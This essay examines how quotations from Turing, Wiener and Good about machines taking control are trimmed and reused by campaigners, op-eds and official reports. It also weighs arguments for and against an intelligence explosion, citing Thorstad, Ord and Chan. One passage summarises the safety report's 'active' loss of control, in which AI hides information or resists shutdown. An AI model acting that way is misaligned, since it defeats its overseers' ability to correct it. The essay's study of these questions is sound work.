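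Barrat calls this a "late-in-the-game U-turn", but Good had seen the danger long before. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. The outcome might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener gave his Chicago lecture the same year, and both men thought the outcome depended on the purpose people gave the machine.

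In a 1962 essay that Barrat quotes, Good expected intelligent machines to cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. He also expected them to suggest remedies for both. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good emphasised the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he still thought might be only a few decades away. He proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

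Good therefore believed in the danger before and after 1965, but he changed his mind about how things would turn out, and the reason he gave was competition between countries. This is a judgement about governments, and his work on neural networks does not make him a better guide to it than any other well-informed observer of the Cold War.

The 1998 note is good evidence that Good came to fear extinction, but it does not make the 1965 passage a warning, because he wrote that passage in a chapter recommending early construction. Advocates who want to cite Good on the danger can quote the 1959 report, where he mentions extermination outright, or the 1998 note, keeping the word "suspects". If they want to cite him on the mechanism, they can quote the 1965 chapter and add that he then favoured building the machine. Quoting the chapter and the note with their dates would show readers that Good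 kept the same argument but reversed his view of where it led.

People who looked up Good's chapter would not have learned of the reversal. Virginia Tech, where he had been a professor, reissued the chapter as a technical report in 2005, and the abstract still began with the sentence about survival.

### From a better machine to an explosion

Chalmers's 2010 article is the main philosophical reconstruction of the argument. He goes from human-level AI to "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and then to a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to this last level, "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". The sequence continues if every machine does what it is capable of.

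The sequence can continue without exploding, so Good's argument needs an extra premise, which Chalmers identified and called the proportionality thesis. In the wording Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a machine with a score of 100 designs a successor with a score of 110. If each later machine also manages a 10 per cent gain, the score after *n* generations is

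$$I_n = 100 \times 1.1^n,$$

and the twenty-fifth successor scores more than ten times as much as the original. Now suppose that each gain is half the size of the one before, so that the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on. Then

$$I_n = 120 - 20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

and no machine ever reaches 120. In both cases every machine designs a better one, exactly as Good's third step says. Only the first case leaves human intelligence far behind, so his fourth step does not follow from his third.

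The AI researcher Toby Walsh made this point against Chalmers. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, quotes him as saying that a system might improve itself an infinite number of times while the overall change in its intelligence "could be bounded". Walsh also argued that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence needed to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Good can reply that his definition covers every intellectual activity, including machine design. But then a machine that beats people at almost everything except designing AI would not count as ultraintelligent, and Good's argument would not apply to it.

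Yudkowsky compared the problem to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because some neutrons were delayed. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky described a "fizzle" when *k* is below one, which could happen if, for instance, most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal gain. With *k* slightly above one, he expected "combustion", a steady acceleration like that of the world economy. He used "explosion" only for a *k* well above one. He supported this last case by arguing that evolution had produced large gains in human ability without exponentially more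 effort, and that AI could enlarge and speed up its own brain, which people never could. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but did not address which of these cases would hold.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad attacks the argument at the same point with evidence from the history of research. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level, but he sees no good reason to expect growth fast enough, for long enough, to produce machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

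His central reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and none are put back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same sum led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips, the favourite example of people who expect an explosion, follow the same pattern. The industry kept doubling their capacity every two years or so, but only by adding people and money, because the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

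Fast growth also tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model, population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing this way.

Thorstad argues that an explosion is an extraordinary claim, so its proponents must supply extraordinary evidence. His argument depends heavily on how improbable the claim looks at the outset. Someone could reply that machines which design their own successors have no precedent, so the record of human researchers is a weak guide. That reply would weaken Thorstad's evidence without providing any evidence for an explosion.

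Thorstad also argues more directly against Bostrom, who supposed that intelligence would go on doubling as hardware and software improved. According to a *Summary* of his paper, fifty years of enormous hardware gains have brought smaller and smaller returns in intelligence, which suggests that AI has been getting harder to improve.

Thorstad presents Good's passage as perhaps the best-known form of the hypothesis, but Good never gave a growth rate. A machine could far surpass people without becoming a thousand times more intelligent, so Thorstad's objection does not refute everything Good wrote. It is enough to defeat Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it gives a serious reason to think that better machines might not lead to one.

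### Replies up to 2026

Thorstad's chip example can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, but progress continued because the number of researchers grew. If AI systems do the research, each advance adds to the supply of researchers, and the outcome depends on whether that supply grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

The forum post *rebooting the singularity* builds on this. It discusses a paper that the post's author wrote with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. The paper separates strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. A commenter objected that copies of one AI are not like newly hired researchers, who bring different training and ideas. The post's author replied that copies of Ava, an imagined talented researcher,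 could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring will eventually run short of talent. The commenter answered that a company made up only of Avas would have all her blind spots.

Chan and colleagues weigh workforce against difficulty using *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below one, continues at the same rate if it is one, and accelerates if it is above one. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

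Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is one of Chan's co-authors. He also co-wrote the panel report that Thorstad cited at the start of his paper, which lamented a tendency to dwell on "radical long-term outcomes" of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are co-authors of Chan's paper too, but it states that the estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models.

The estimates also assume that only ideas limit progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' view that researchers eventually have to test ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power, so a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The data they have suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs,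 but nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more, which limits how often the feedback loop can repeat.

Ord concentrates on this last limit. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, *T*, and the gain in capability on each turn Δ*A*. He proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Bostrom's model, only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

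The loop must turn infinitely many times in a finite period, so each turn must take less time than the one before. Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If some part of each turn always takes at least a week, the loop cannot turn infinitely many times in a finite period, however large the gains.

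Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. But he shows that capability can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity, which is all Good's passage requires. Ord adds that many recent models measure how cheaply AI can do the work of a human researcher, so they describe an explosion of labour. In his view, nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself, which was Good's subject.

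Other sceptics appeal to experience. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses Good under the heading "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation" and says that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. This is evidence against the claim that an explosion has begun, but weaker evidence against Good's conditional claim, since nobody had built the machine he defined. The believers do not claim that the explosion has begun, either. Chan and colleagues wrote nine months later that the gains from automated research had not reached the threshold, though they thought newer systems were probably approaching it. AI researchers remain divided over whether an explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

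## The quotations in op-eds, campaign pages and official reports

Newspaper columns and campaign pages have room for only a line or two of quotation, and usually no footnote. Some still kept Turing's and Good's hedges, and some short persuasive pieces kept more of the two men's wording than longer, more neutral texts did.

### Good's paragraph in TIME

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heads the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A month later, in his TIME article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and discussed the excuses people make for ignoring it.

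Tegmark wrote that people who assume AI will reach the human level and stay there seem to have forgotten Good's "simple counterargument" because it is so old. He quoted Good from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine to "left far behind", ending with an ellipsis. After "ultraintelligent machine" he added "what we now call AGI" in square brackets.

The gloss is wrong by Tegmark's own definitions. Earlier in the article he described AGI as AI that can perform "most intellectual tasks that human beings can", including AI development, and superintelligence as intelligence "far beyond human level". Good's machine far surpasses the cleverest person at everything, so it is a superintelligence.

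This matters because Tegmark was answering people who expect progress to stop at AGI. Good's argument starts from a machine that is already past that point, so it can't show that AI would get past it. Good did discuss the gap between AGI and such a machine, but he claimed only that it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would close it. Tegmark's gloss makes Good's "unquestionably" seem to cover that gap too.

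Tegmark also made his own argument, which needs AGI as its starting point. He wrote that as AI takes over AI research, the work needs fewer and fewer people, and each round of improvement could take weeks or hours instead of years. He added that only physics sets the final limit, at roughly 10³³ times the computing power of the best systems of 2023. A limit that high leaves room for an intelligence explosion but is not evidence that one would happen.

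Tegmark quoted the rest of Good's paragraph several headings later, when he turned to the benefits. He wrote that superintelligence could have a huge upside "if it's aligned" and that Good "put it more succinctly", then quoted the sentence about the last invention, including the proviso about docility. Tegmark used the first half of the paragraph to explain the mechanism and the second half to state the condition for a good outcome, and the text supports both uses. He also kept Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, whereas Russell had chosen to end his quotation from Turing before the mention of a novel.

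The proviso appears only in the second half of the article, and Tegmark never mentioned that Good wanted people to build the machine early. But he offered the passage as an argument that readers could judge. He made no appeal to Good's authority and did not say that Good was a statistician, a code-breaker or a colleague of Turing's. His link leads to a footnote in Wikipedia's article on Good, so a reader could find the original chapter in two steps.

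### Shortening Good for busy readers

In 2022, someone entered a contest for persuasive AI safety arguments with a piece for policymakers and technology executives that consisted mostly of Good's full paragraph, from the definition to the remark about science fiction. The entrant expected some readers to find the piece too long, so they suggested ending it after the quotation and also supplied a one-paragraph alternative.

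Both shorter versions kept Good's words intact, which the entrant had treated as the part worth keeping. They dropped the entrant's comment that history had proved Good right because far more people now took his concern seriously. Cutting that comment for brevity also improved the entry by removing its weakest claim, since a worry can become popular without being correct.

The website organism.earth leaves out the proviso in its page of quotations from Good's chapter. It ends the famous sentence at "need ever make", with a full stop and no mark of omission, though the page has room for several less important sentences about pulse rates and the storage of meaning. It also includes Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early and his forecast that somebody would probably build one within the twentieth century, both of which advocates usually leave out. A reader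 would get a fairly accurate idea of Good's enthusiasm but would not learn that he had set a condition.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, quoted a different part of Good's passage. In October 2024, its *Quotes* page started the quotation at "An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and continued to the end of the proviso that the machine be docile. This omits the definition and the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good seems to assert the first step of his argument without a reason. The proviso is useful to a campaign against superintelligence because it prompts readers to ask what happens if the machine is not docile. This may be why PauseAI kept it when less worried people did not.

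The page describes Good as "Cryptologist at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing". This is true, but an odd choice for a passage about machine design. Good also studied neural networks and was a professor of statistics, and either fact would better explain why he might have had something useful to say.

### How Turing's ending shrank to ten words

The end of Turing's Manchester talk, from "it seems probable" to "Erewhon", is 68 words long. Quotewise, a general collection of quotations, includes the whole passage. Russell used 35 of these words in his written testimony of July 2023, including the hedge "it seems probable". When he spoke to the senators, he used about 14 and left out the hedge.

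Ten days later the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a selection of remarks from the hearing. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) quotes Russell's spoken version word for word, including his complaint that people have "pretty much completely ignored this warning". But the quotation marks show only where Russell's words begin and end, so readers cannot tell from the page which words were Turing's.

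The group also left out what Russell had told the subcommittee less than a minute earlier, that large language models are not AGI. His remark about Turing is followed on the page by one about recalling AI systems from the market, then one about developers who excuse their language models for having "no notion of truth". A reader of the list would naturally suppose that Turing was warning about the same products. The page points to a recording of the hearing, but to find Turing's text, a reader would also need to know that Russell had submitted a written statement with a footnote.

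In his 2024 Kavli Prize speech in Oslo, which a Norwegian science website published as an opinion piece, Russell cut the Turing quotation to ten words: "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He followed them with "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it." He had taken the word "hurt" from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1609 that the mechanical arts serve "as well for hurt as for remedy". Turing's paragraph does not mention hurt, and Russell's next few sentences, about machines with the wrong objectives, are his own argument. An editor probably wrote the reworded version of Turing's line in the summary above the speech, since Russell quotes Turing correctly in the speech itself.

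PauseAI's quotations page of 2024 includes the same ten words, among 48 of the 68 in Turing's passage. It keeps "It seems probable", "At some stage" and the clause about the machines' ability to converse "to sharpen their wits", and marks one cut with dots. Russell had replaced that clause with dots, so whoever compiled the page did not copy the passage from his testimony. PauseAI's readers therefore saw one of Turing's two reasons for his conclusion, which the senators did not see.

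By March 2026, however, the front page of PauseAI's site, *DON'T LET AI COMPANIES GAMBLE WITH OUR FUTURE*, quoted only the ten words, after an ellipsis.

| Version | Turing's words | "it seems probable" | Machines converse | "At some stage" | Pointer to Turing's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's written testimony, July 2023 | 35 | kept | left out | kept | title, year and archive |
| Russell's spoken statement, July 2023 | about 14 | left out | left out | left out | year |
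| Center for AI Policy, August 2023 | about 14 | left out | left out | left out | year |
| Russell in Oslo, 2024 | 10 | left out | left out | left out | year |
| PauseAI, quotations page, 2024 | 48 | kept | kept | kept | none |
| PauseAI, front page, 2026 | 10 | left out | left out | left out | none |

Most of these cuts are easy to defend individually. Russell had a few minutes to speak, the Center for AI Policy was quoting Russell, and a front page needs short lines. But each person who started from a shortened version inherited the earlier cuts and could make more without noticing how much was already missing. The ten words that remain sound the most alarming on their own, but they also depend most on the rest of the passage. In the original, "therefore" connected them to a reason, and "the machines" referred to machines that had already surpassed people.

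PauseAI's front page doesn't explain what "the machines" refers to in its Turing quotation, and a visitor in 2026 would probably think of chatbots. The quotations from other individuals on the page all include a hedge or a condition. Geoffrey Hinton begins with "If you take the existential risk seriously", the physicist Stephen Hawking says that AI "could" end the human race, Bengio says that rogue AI "may" be dangerous, and Russell says what will happen "If we pursue" the current approach. Turing looks like the most certain of the five, although he had hedged as much as any of them.

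The front page also calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Placing Turing's quotation under that demand suggests he would have supported it, but in his other 1951 talk he recommended trying to build a thinking machine.

### Sources, and details that repetition adds

Neither of PauseAI's pages gives a title or date for Turing's words. The quotations page gives both only for the novelist Samuel Butler ("Darwin among the Machines", 1863) and gives no source for the scientists. It also cuts off Turing's sentence just before he mentions Butler, so readers cannot tell from the page that Turing was citing him.

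A campaign page could give the source of a quotation in half a line, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. The Turing Digital Archive's *Turing Quotes*, a page from King's College, Cambridge, gives a document and image number after each quotation, such as "AMT/B/19 image 3". It also warns that Turing may have made up one verse as a spoof of the astronomer Arthur Eddington, or may have been quoting him.

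Some retellings add details. In a blog post about an article by Russell, Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quoted the passage with "It seems probable" intact and the omission marked, but wrote that Turing said it "while answering a question during a lecture". The passage comes from the end of a talk that Turing had typed out beforehand. The mistake makes it seem like a spontaneous remark, which gives readers less reason to take it seriously.

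Tegmark gave a looser version in a radio interview in October 2025, shortly after his institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he says that according to Turing, if people ever build "a new species of superintelligent robots", the "default outcome" is that the robots are in charge. Tegmark added the species and the robots, as Turing's learning machine had a typewriter keyboard and essentially no body. But Tegmark's "if" keeps Turing's opening assumption that such machines are possible, which Russell left out of his testimony. "Default outcome" is also a reasonable modern equivalent of "we should have to expect", because it allows that people might change the result.

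*Prospect* wrongly placed Turing's 1951 words in his 1950 paper, but it did tell readers that his attitude was uncertain, which none of the campaign pages do. After quoting the line about control, it remarked that this was not a new fear, "if indeed fear it was".

### Names without quotations in official reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that Bengio chaired for about thirty governments, mentions Turing, Good and Wiener in only one sentence, as pioneers who "expressed concerns about loss of control". It cites three references but doesn't quote the men. The 2026 edition also names all three and cites references without quoting them.

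"Expressed concerns" is careful wording that suits Wiener best. For Turing, it is easier to defend than "warned", at least if the reference is to the BBC talk. Whether it suits Good depends on which text a reader looks up, since in 1965 he mentioned the danger while urging people to build an ultraintelligent machine.

The sentence matters little to the report's discussion, which a reader could follow equally well without having heard of Turing. It is there to show that the concern goes back to the early days of computing. In the next sentence, Bengio and his co-authors explain that the concern has become more prominent partly because some researchers now expect highly capable AI sooner. They then describe a disagreement among living experts, some of whom consider loss of control implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserves attention because it could be so severe. They also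 wrote, in January 2025, that existing systems were not capable of undermining human control.

The report also distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the "active" kind, AI systems work against the people who are supposed to oversee them, for instance by hiding information or making themselves hard to shut down. In the "passive" kind, people hand decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they stop checking because they trust the results. The rest of the chapter is mostly about active loss of control, because experts discuss it more.

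Wiener's sentence about a machine too fast to correct fits the passive kind better, as does the growing dependence on machines in *Erewhon*, which Turing mentioned. A reader who sees the three names at the start of the chapter could easily assume that all three had described the active kind.

If the three references follow the order of the names, Wiener's is number 580, which is cited again a few pages later for the statement that many people regard goal misspecification as a main cause of misalignment. This second use is more exact because Wiener wrote about that problem. Most short texts that mention him only list him with Turing and Good as someone who was worried about AI.

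Like the official report, *TASRA*, the 2023 paper that quotes six words of Wiener, gives references. It cites two texts by Turing from 1951, which is helpful because Critch and Russell's word "warnings" fits one of his talks much better than the other. They also credit Good with pointing out the "additional threat" of rapid self-improvement. The mechanism is Good's, but the word "threat" does not fit his chapter, which begins by recommending the machine.

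PauseAI's quotations page includes Turing's "It seems probable" and Good's proviso, while the official report omits both. But the report also omits the claims that those hedges limited. It does not state that machines will take control or that an intelligence explosion is certain, so readers have no such claim to misread, and they can look up the references to learn what the three men thought. Omitting a hedge does most harm when the sentence it belonged to is still there, as on PauseAI's front page.

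### Bletchley Park and the House of Lords

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The setting let the hosts associate the event with Turing without quoting him, and the declaration that the participating countries signed does not mention Turing, Wiener or Good. A week later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned two of the organisers, and its chair introduced Bletchley Park only as the place where the summit had been held.

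The link to Bletchley would have been a weak argument anyway. People there broke ciphers, and although Good and Turing did also talk about intelligent machines, Turing's remarks about control came six years after the war and Good's chapter came twenty years after it. The venue shows that Britain had a part in the history of computing. That is a good reason to hold a summit there, but it isn't evidence about the danger of AI.

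British legislators have mostly used the three men's ideas without naming them. The House of Lords debated AI on 24 July 2023, the day before Russell's Senate appearance. According to Hansard (2023), Lord Ravensdale opened by saying that some large language models would probably be able to pass "the famous Turing test". Like Bengio in Washington, he used Turing to measure progress and did not mention Turing's prediction. He described a superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area", which is close to Good's definition, without naming Good. He illustrated the danger with the Aztecs, who saw the sails of Cortés's fleet on the horizon in 1519.

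By January 2026 Good's phrase had become ordinary vocabulary. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron spoke of machines that improve themselves, "possibly leading to a superintelligence explosion" (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Strasburger described "a so-called intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs better successors "so rapidly that humans cannot intervene in time". His speech as recorded in Hansard (2026) mentions neither Good nor Wiener, although the first half of that description is Good's idea and the second half closely resembles Wiener's condition. He presented it as one possible route to disaster. Without a famous name to rely on, he had to explain the mechanism, and he kept both its conditional form and the point about speed that people who quote Wiener often cut.

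The peers relied on living authorities instead. Lord Fairfax cited Nobel Prize winners and company heads, including Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Baroness Cass said she could discard some of her quotations because other speakers had already read them out, then added, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". This appeal differs from one to Turing because an executive who admits that his product may be dangerous seems to be speaking against his own interests, though critics reply that he is advertising its power.

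Quotations from living people also lost their hedges. The 8 January debate was about a warning from the head of MI5, the British security service, who had spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library printed this wording in its briefing. Although the question under debate contained the full sentence, Lord Fairfax omitted "potential future" when he quoted it in his opening speech.

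In the debate of 29 January, the Bishop of Hereford appealed to a much older authority, calling Thomas Aquinas "prescient" for having said that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices as well as the greatest virtues. The sentence is from René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637) and is about human minds. The bishop's argument that intelligence does not guarantee good conduct does not depend on who said it first, so the mistake does not weaken it.

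## How much an old expert warning can prove

Advocates have used Turing, Wiener and Good to support four claims: that worry about AI is old, that serious people have shared it, that the danger is real, and that it is urgent now. An accurate, dated quotation proves that the worry is old. It also shows that a serious person shared it, provided it keeps the hedges that show how firmly he held the view. Before treating the quotation as evidence that the danger is real, readers also need to know whether the author was in a position to judge and how he reached his opinion. The old texts contain almost no evidence of urgency, since nobody writing in 1951 or 1965 could have known how close the machines of 2023 were to being dangerous.

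### Walton's questions

In *On a Razor's Edge*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2014) treats the appeal to authority as a provisional argument. If an expert asserts something within their subject, it is reasonable to presume it is true until there is evidence against it. Logic textbooks traditionally treated such appeals as fallacies, which Walton thought too harsh because people cannot avoid relying on experts.

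Walton gives six questions for testing an argument from expert opinion. How credible is the person as an expert? Is the claim in the person's field? What exactly did the person assert that implies the claim? Is the person trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Is the assertion based on evidence? If someone asks one of these questions and gets no adequate answer, the argument fails until someone provides one. *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) calls Walton's questions useful but "fairly unsystematic".

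Walton insists on questioning expert opinions because people give them too much credit, and anyone who raises a doubt can look presumptuous. Few senators, for example, would want to be seen arguing with Turing, the founder of computer science. Walton also discusses Mizrahi, who argued in 2013 that an expert's word is weak evidence or none at all, because experts are only slightly more accurate than chance.

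All three men were credible scientists, but it is less clear that they were speaking about their own fields. Turing knew as much as anybody in 1951 about whether a machine could learn to think. But whether such machines would take control also depends on money, weapons, laws and politics, about which he had no special knowledge. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) warn in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that eminent people speaking outside their expertise are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, "no matter how stellar they are in their own field". Wiener has the strongest claim to relevant expertise of the three, because his sentence about purpose concerns machines that act too fast for anyone to correct, and he had worked on feedback since the war.

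The quotations are weakest as evidence because of what they assert. Turing's and Good's claims are conditional, so neither implies that a danger exists unless somebody shows that the condition holds, and Wiener's sentence is advice. An audience that hears a trimmed quotation can't properly assess what the expert asserted because it doesn't know the full statement.

Turing may have been joking about machines taking control. If so, his remark is not a reason to expect it, although it may still happen. Walton, borrowing from the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that only removes a reason for believing it. Evidence that Turing was joking is of the second kind. Similarly, an object that looks red is probably red, but learning that it is under a red light removes that reason for thinking so, even though the object may still be red.

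Turing, Wiener and Good could still have been biased, even though none of them had shares in an AI company. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves points out that Turing described some of his own arguments in 1950 as "recitations tending to produce belief", and concludes that he was making propaganda for machine intelligence. Someone who wants people to believe in powerful machines has a motive to exaggerate what those machines will do, and critics say much the same about AI companies today.

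Other experts disagreed, as Samuel's reply to Wiener shows, and some still do. TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026) reports on *Turing's Mistake*, a new book by the computer scientist Peter Denning. He argues that AI research has long rested on a mistaken assumption Turing made in 1950, and he says that AI will never master tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but can't put into words. When experts disagree, quoting one of them cannot settle the matter, so readers have to examine the experts' reasons.

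All three men gave some reasons for their warnings, and an audience that has those reasons can judge them largely without regard to who wrote them. Turing did not ask for deference in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought publishing conjectures could do no harm provided "it is made clear which are proved facts and which are conjectures". In the Manchester talk, he marked his claim as a conjecture with the words "it seems probable", which Russell left out when he spoke to the senators.

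### Three warnings or one

Three experts who agree are better evidence than one only if they reached their opinions separately. Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would warn of a danger 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. (If Mizrahi is right about experts, the true figure is usually close to 1, and a warning changes very little.)

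Good reasoned this way himself. Barrat explains, in the extract from his book that Gizmodo published, that Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have changed his mind if he had been certain that God did not exist.

Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent warning multiplies the odds by 3, so after three of them the odds are

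$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 3,$$

or 3 to 1, and the reader should think the danger 75 per cent likely. But if two of the experts merely echo the other one, their warnings add nothing. The odds are then

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3},$$

or 1 to 3, which is 25 per cent. A speech that quotes all three would look the same in either case.

The warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good were only partly independent of one another. Turing and Wiener both referred to Butler, and Wiener had done so by 1948, three years before Turing's talks. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* quotes Wiener as saying that the automatic factory makes the dominance of machines, as Butler imagined it, "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war.

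Turing and Wiener took the idea from Butler's novel, but Butler had never seen a computer, so each had to judge from his own work whether it deserved attention. Good's view is harder to separate from Turing's, though Good also studied neural networks after Turing's death. If the second and third warnings each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the reader's estimate would be about 43 per cent. Nobody knows the right figure, but treating the three warnings as wholly independent is a mistake.

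Turing, Wiener and Good did not all warn of the same thing. Wiener wrote about factories and "mechanical slaves" in the 1948 passage, and about machines too fast to correct in 1960. Turing expected machines to outthink people, and Good, in 1965, wanted somebody to build such a machine soon. When the *International AI Safety Report* lists their names side by side, readers can easily assume that all three supported the same claim.

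### Finding a warning by looking for one

These calculations assume that the reader chose the experts first and then found out what they thought. A speechwriter is more likely to decide to use a warning first and then look for a famous scientist who gave one. By the 1960s several eminent scientists had written about thinking machines, and novelists had made the idea of machines taking over familiar, so a quotable warning would probably exist even if there were no danger.

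Suppose the chance of finding one is 95 per cent if the danger is real and 90 per cent if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06, and the reader's odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{95}{90} \approx 0.117,$$

which is a probability of about 10.5 per cent. The quotation may be accurate and its author brilliant, but the reader has learned almost nothing about whether the danger is real.

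People select passages as well as authors. The contributor who posted *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong chose passages that matched the site's concerns. A sceptic could search journals from the same decade and cite Samuel's rebuttal of Wiener instead.

A fairer method is to choose a group of experts before looking at what they said. Turing gave "Can Digital Computers Think?" in a BBC series with four other computing pioneers: Douglas Hartree, Max Newman, Maurice Wilkes and Freddie Williams. Advocates rarely quote the other four. Proudfoot's article for IEEE Spectrum describes Turing as almost alone in taking the machines' side, so a poll of all five would probably have been much less striking than the quotation. But someone who is nearly alone and turns out to be right deserves extra weight, and Turing made a forecast with a date that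 people can judge him by.

### Turing's fifty-year forecast

In the imitation game of Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine in one of the roles as when a man pretended to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly distinguishes this criterion from Turing's prediction. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes, which means it would fool people at least 30 per cent of the time.

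Turing specified a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer had more than that by 2000. Programs that could pass as human took longer. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. The older GPT-3.5 passed in 20 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22 per cent. In a controlled test with five-minute conversations, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that GPT-4 was judged human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent.

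By this measure Turing's forecast came true in about 2023, some 23 years late. The comparison is rough, because the interrogators in these tests talked to one player at a time instead of two. Models have since met Turing's stricter criterion. *Who are you?* cites a test in which GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, passed as human in 73 per cent of games. In May 2026 UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* announced the first study using Turing's own method in which people took models for human as often as they did actual humans.

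Turing gave a much longer estimate on the radio in January 1952. He thought a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance in a game with, in Newman's words, "no questions barred". Proudfoot relies on this estimate when she calls it a myth that Turing predicted a machine would pass his test around 2000. She is right that fooling people 30 per cent of the time is not passing, but her article leaves out the fifty-year forecast that led to the myth.

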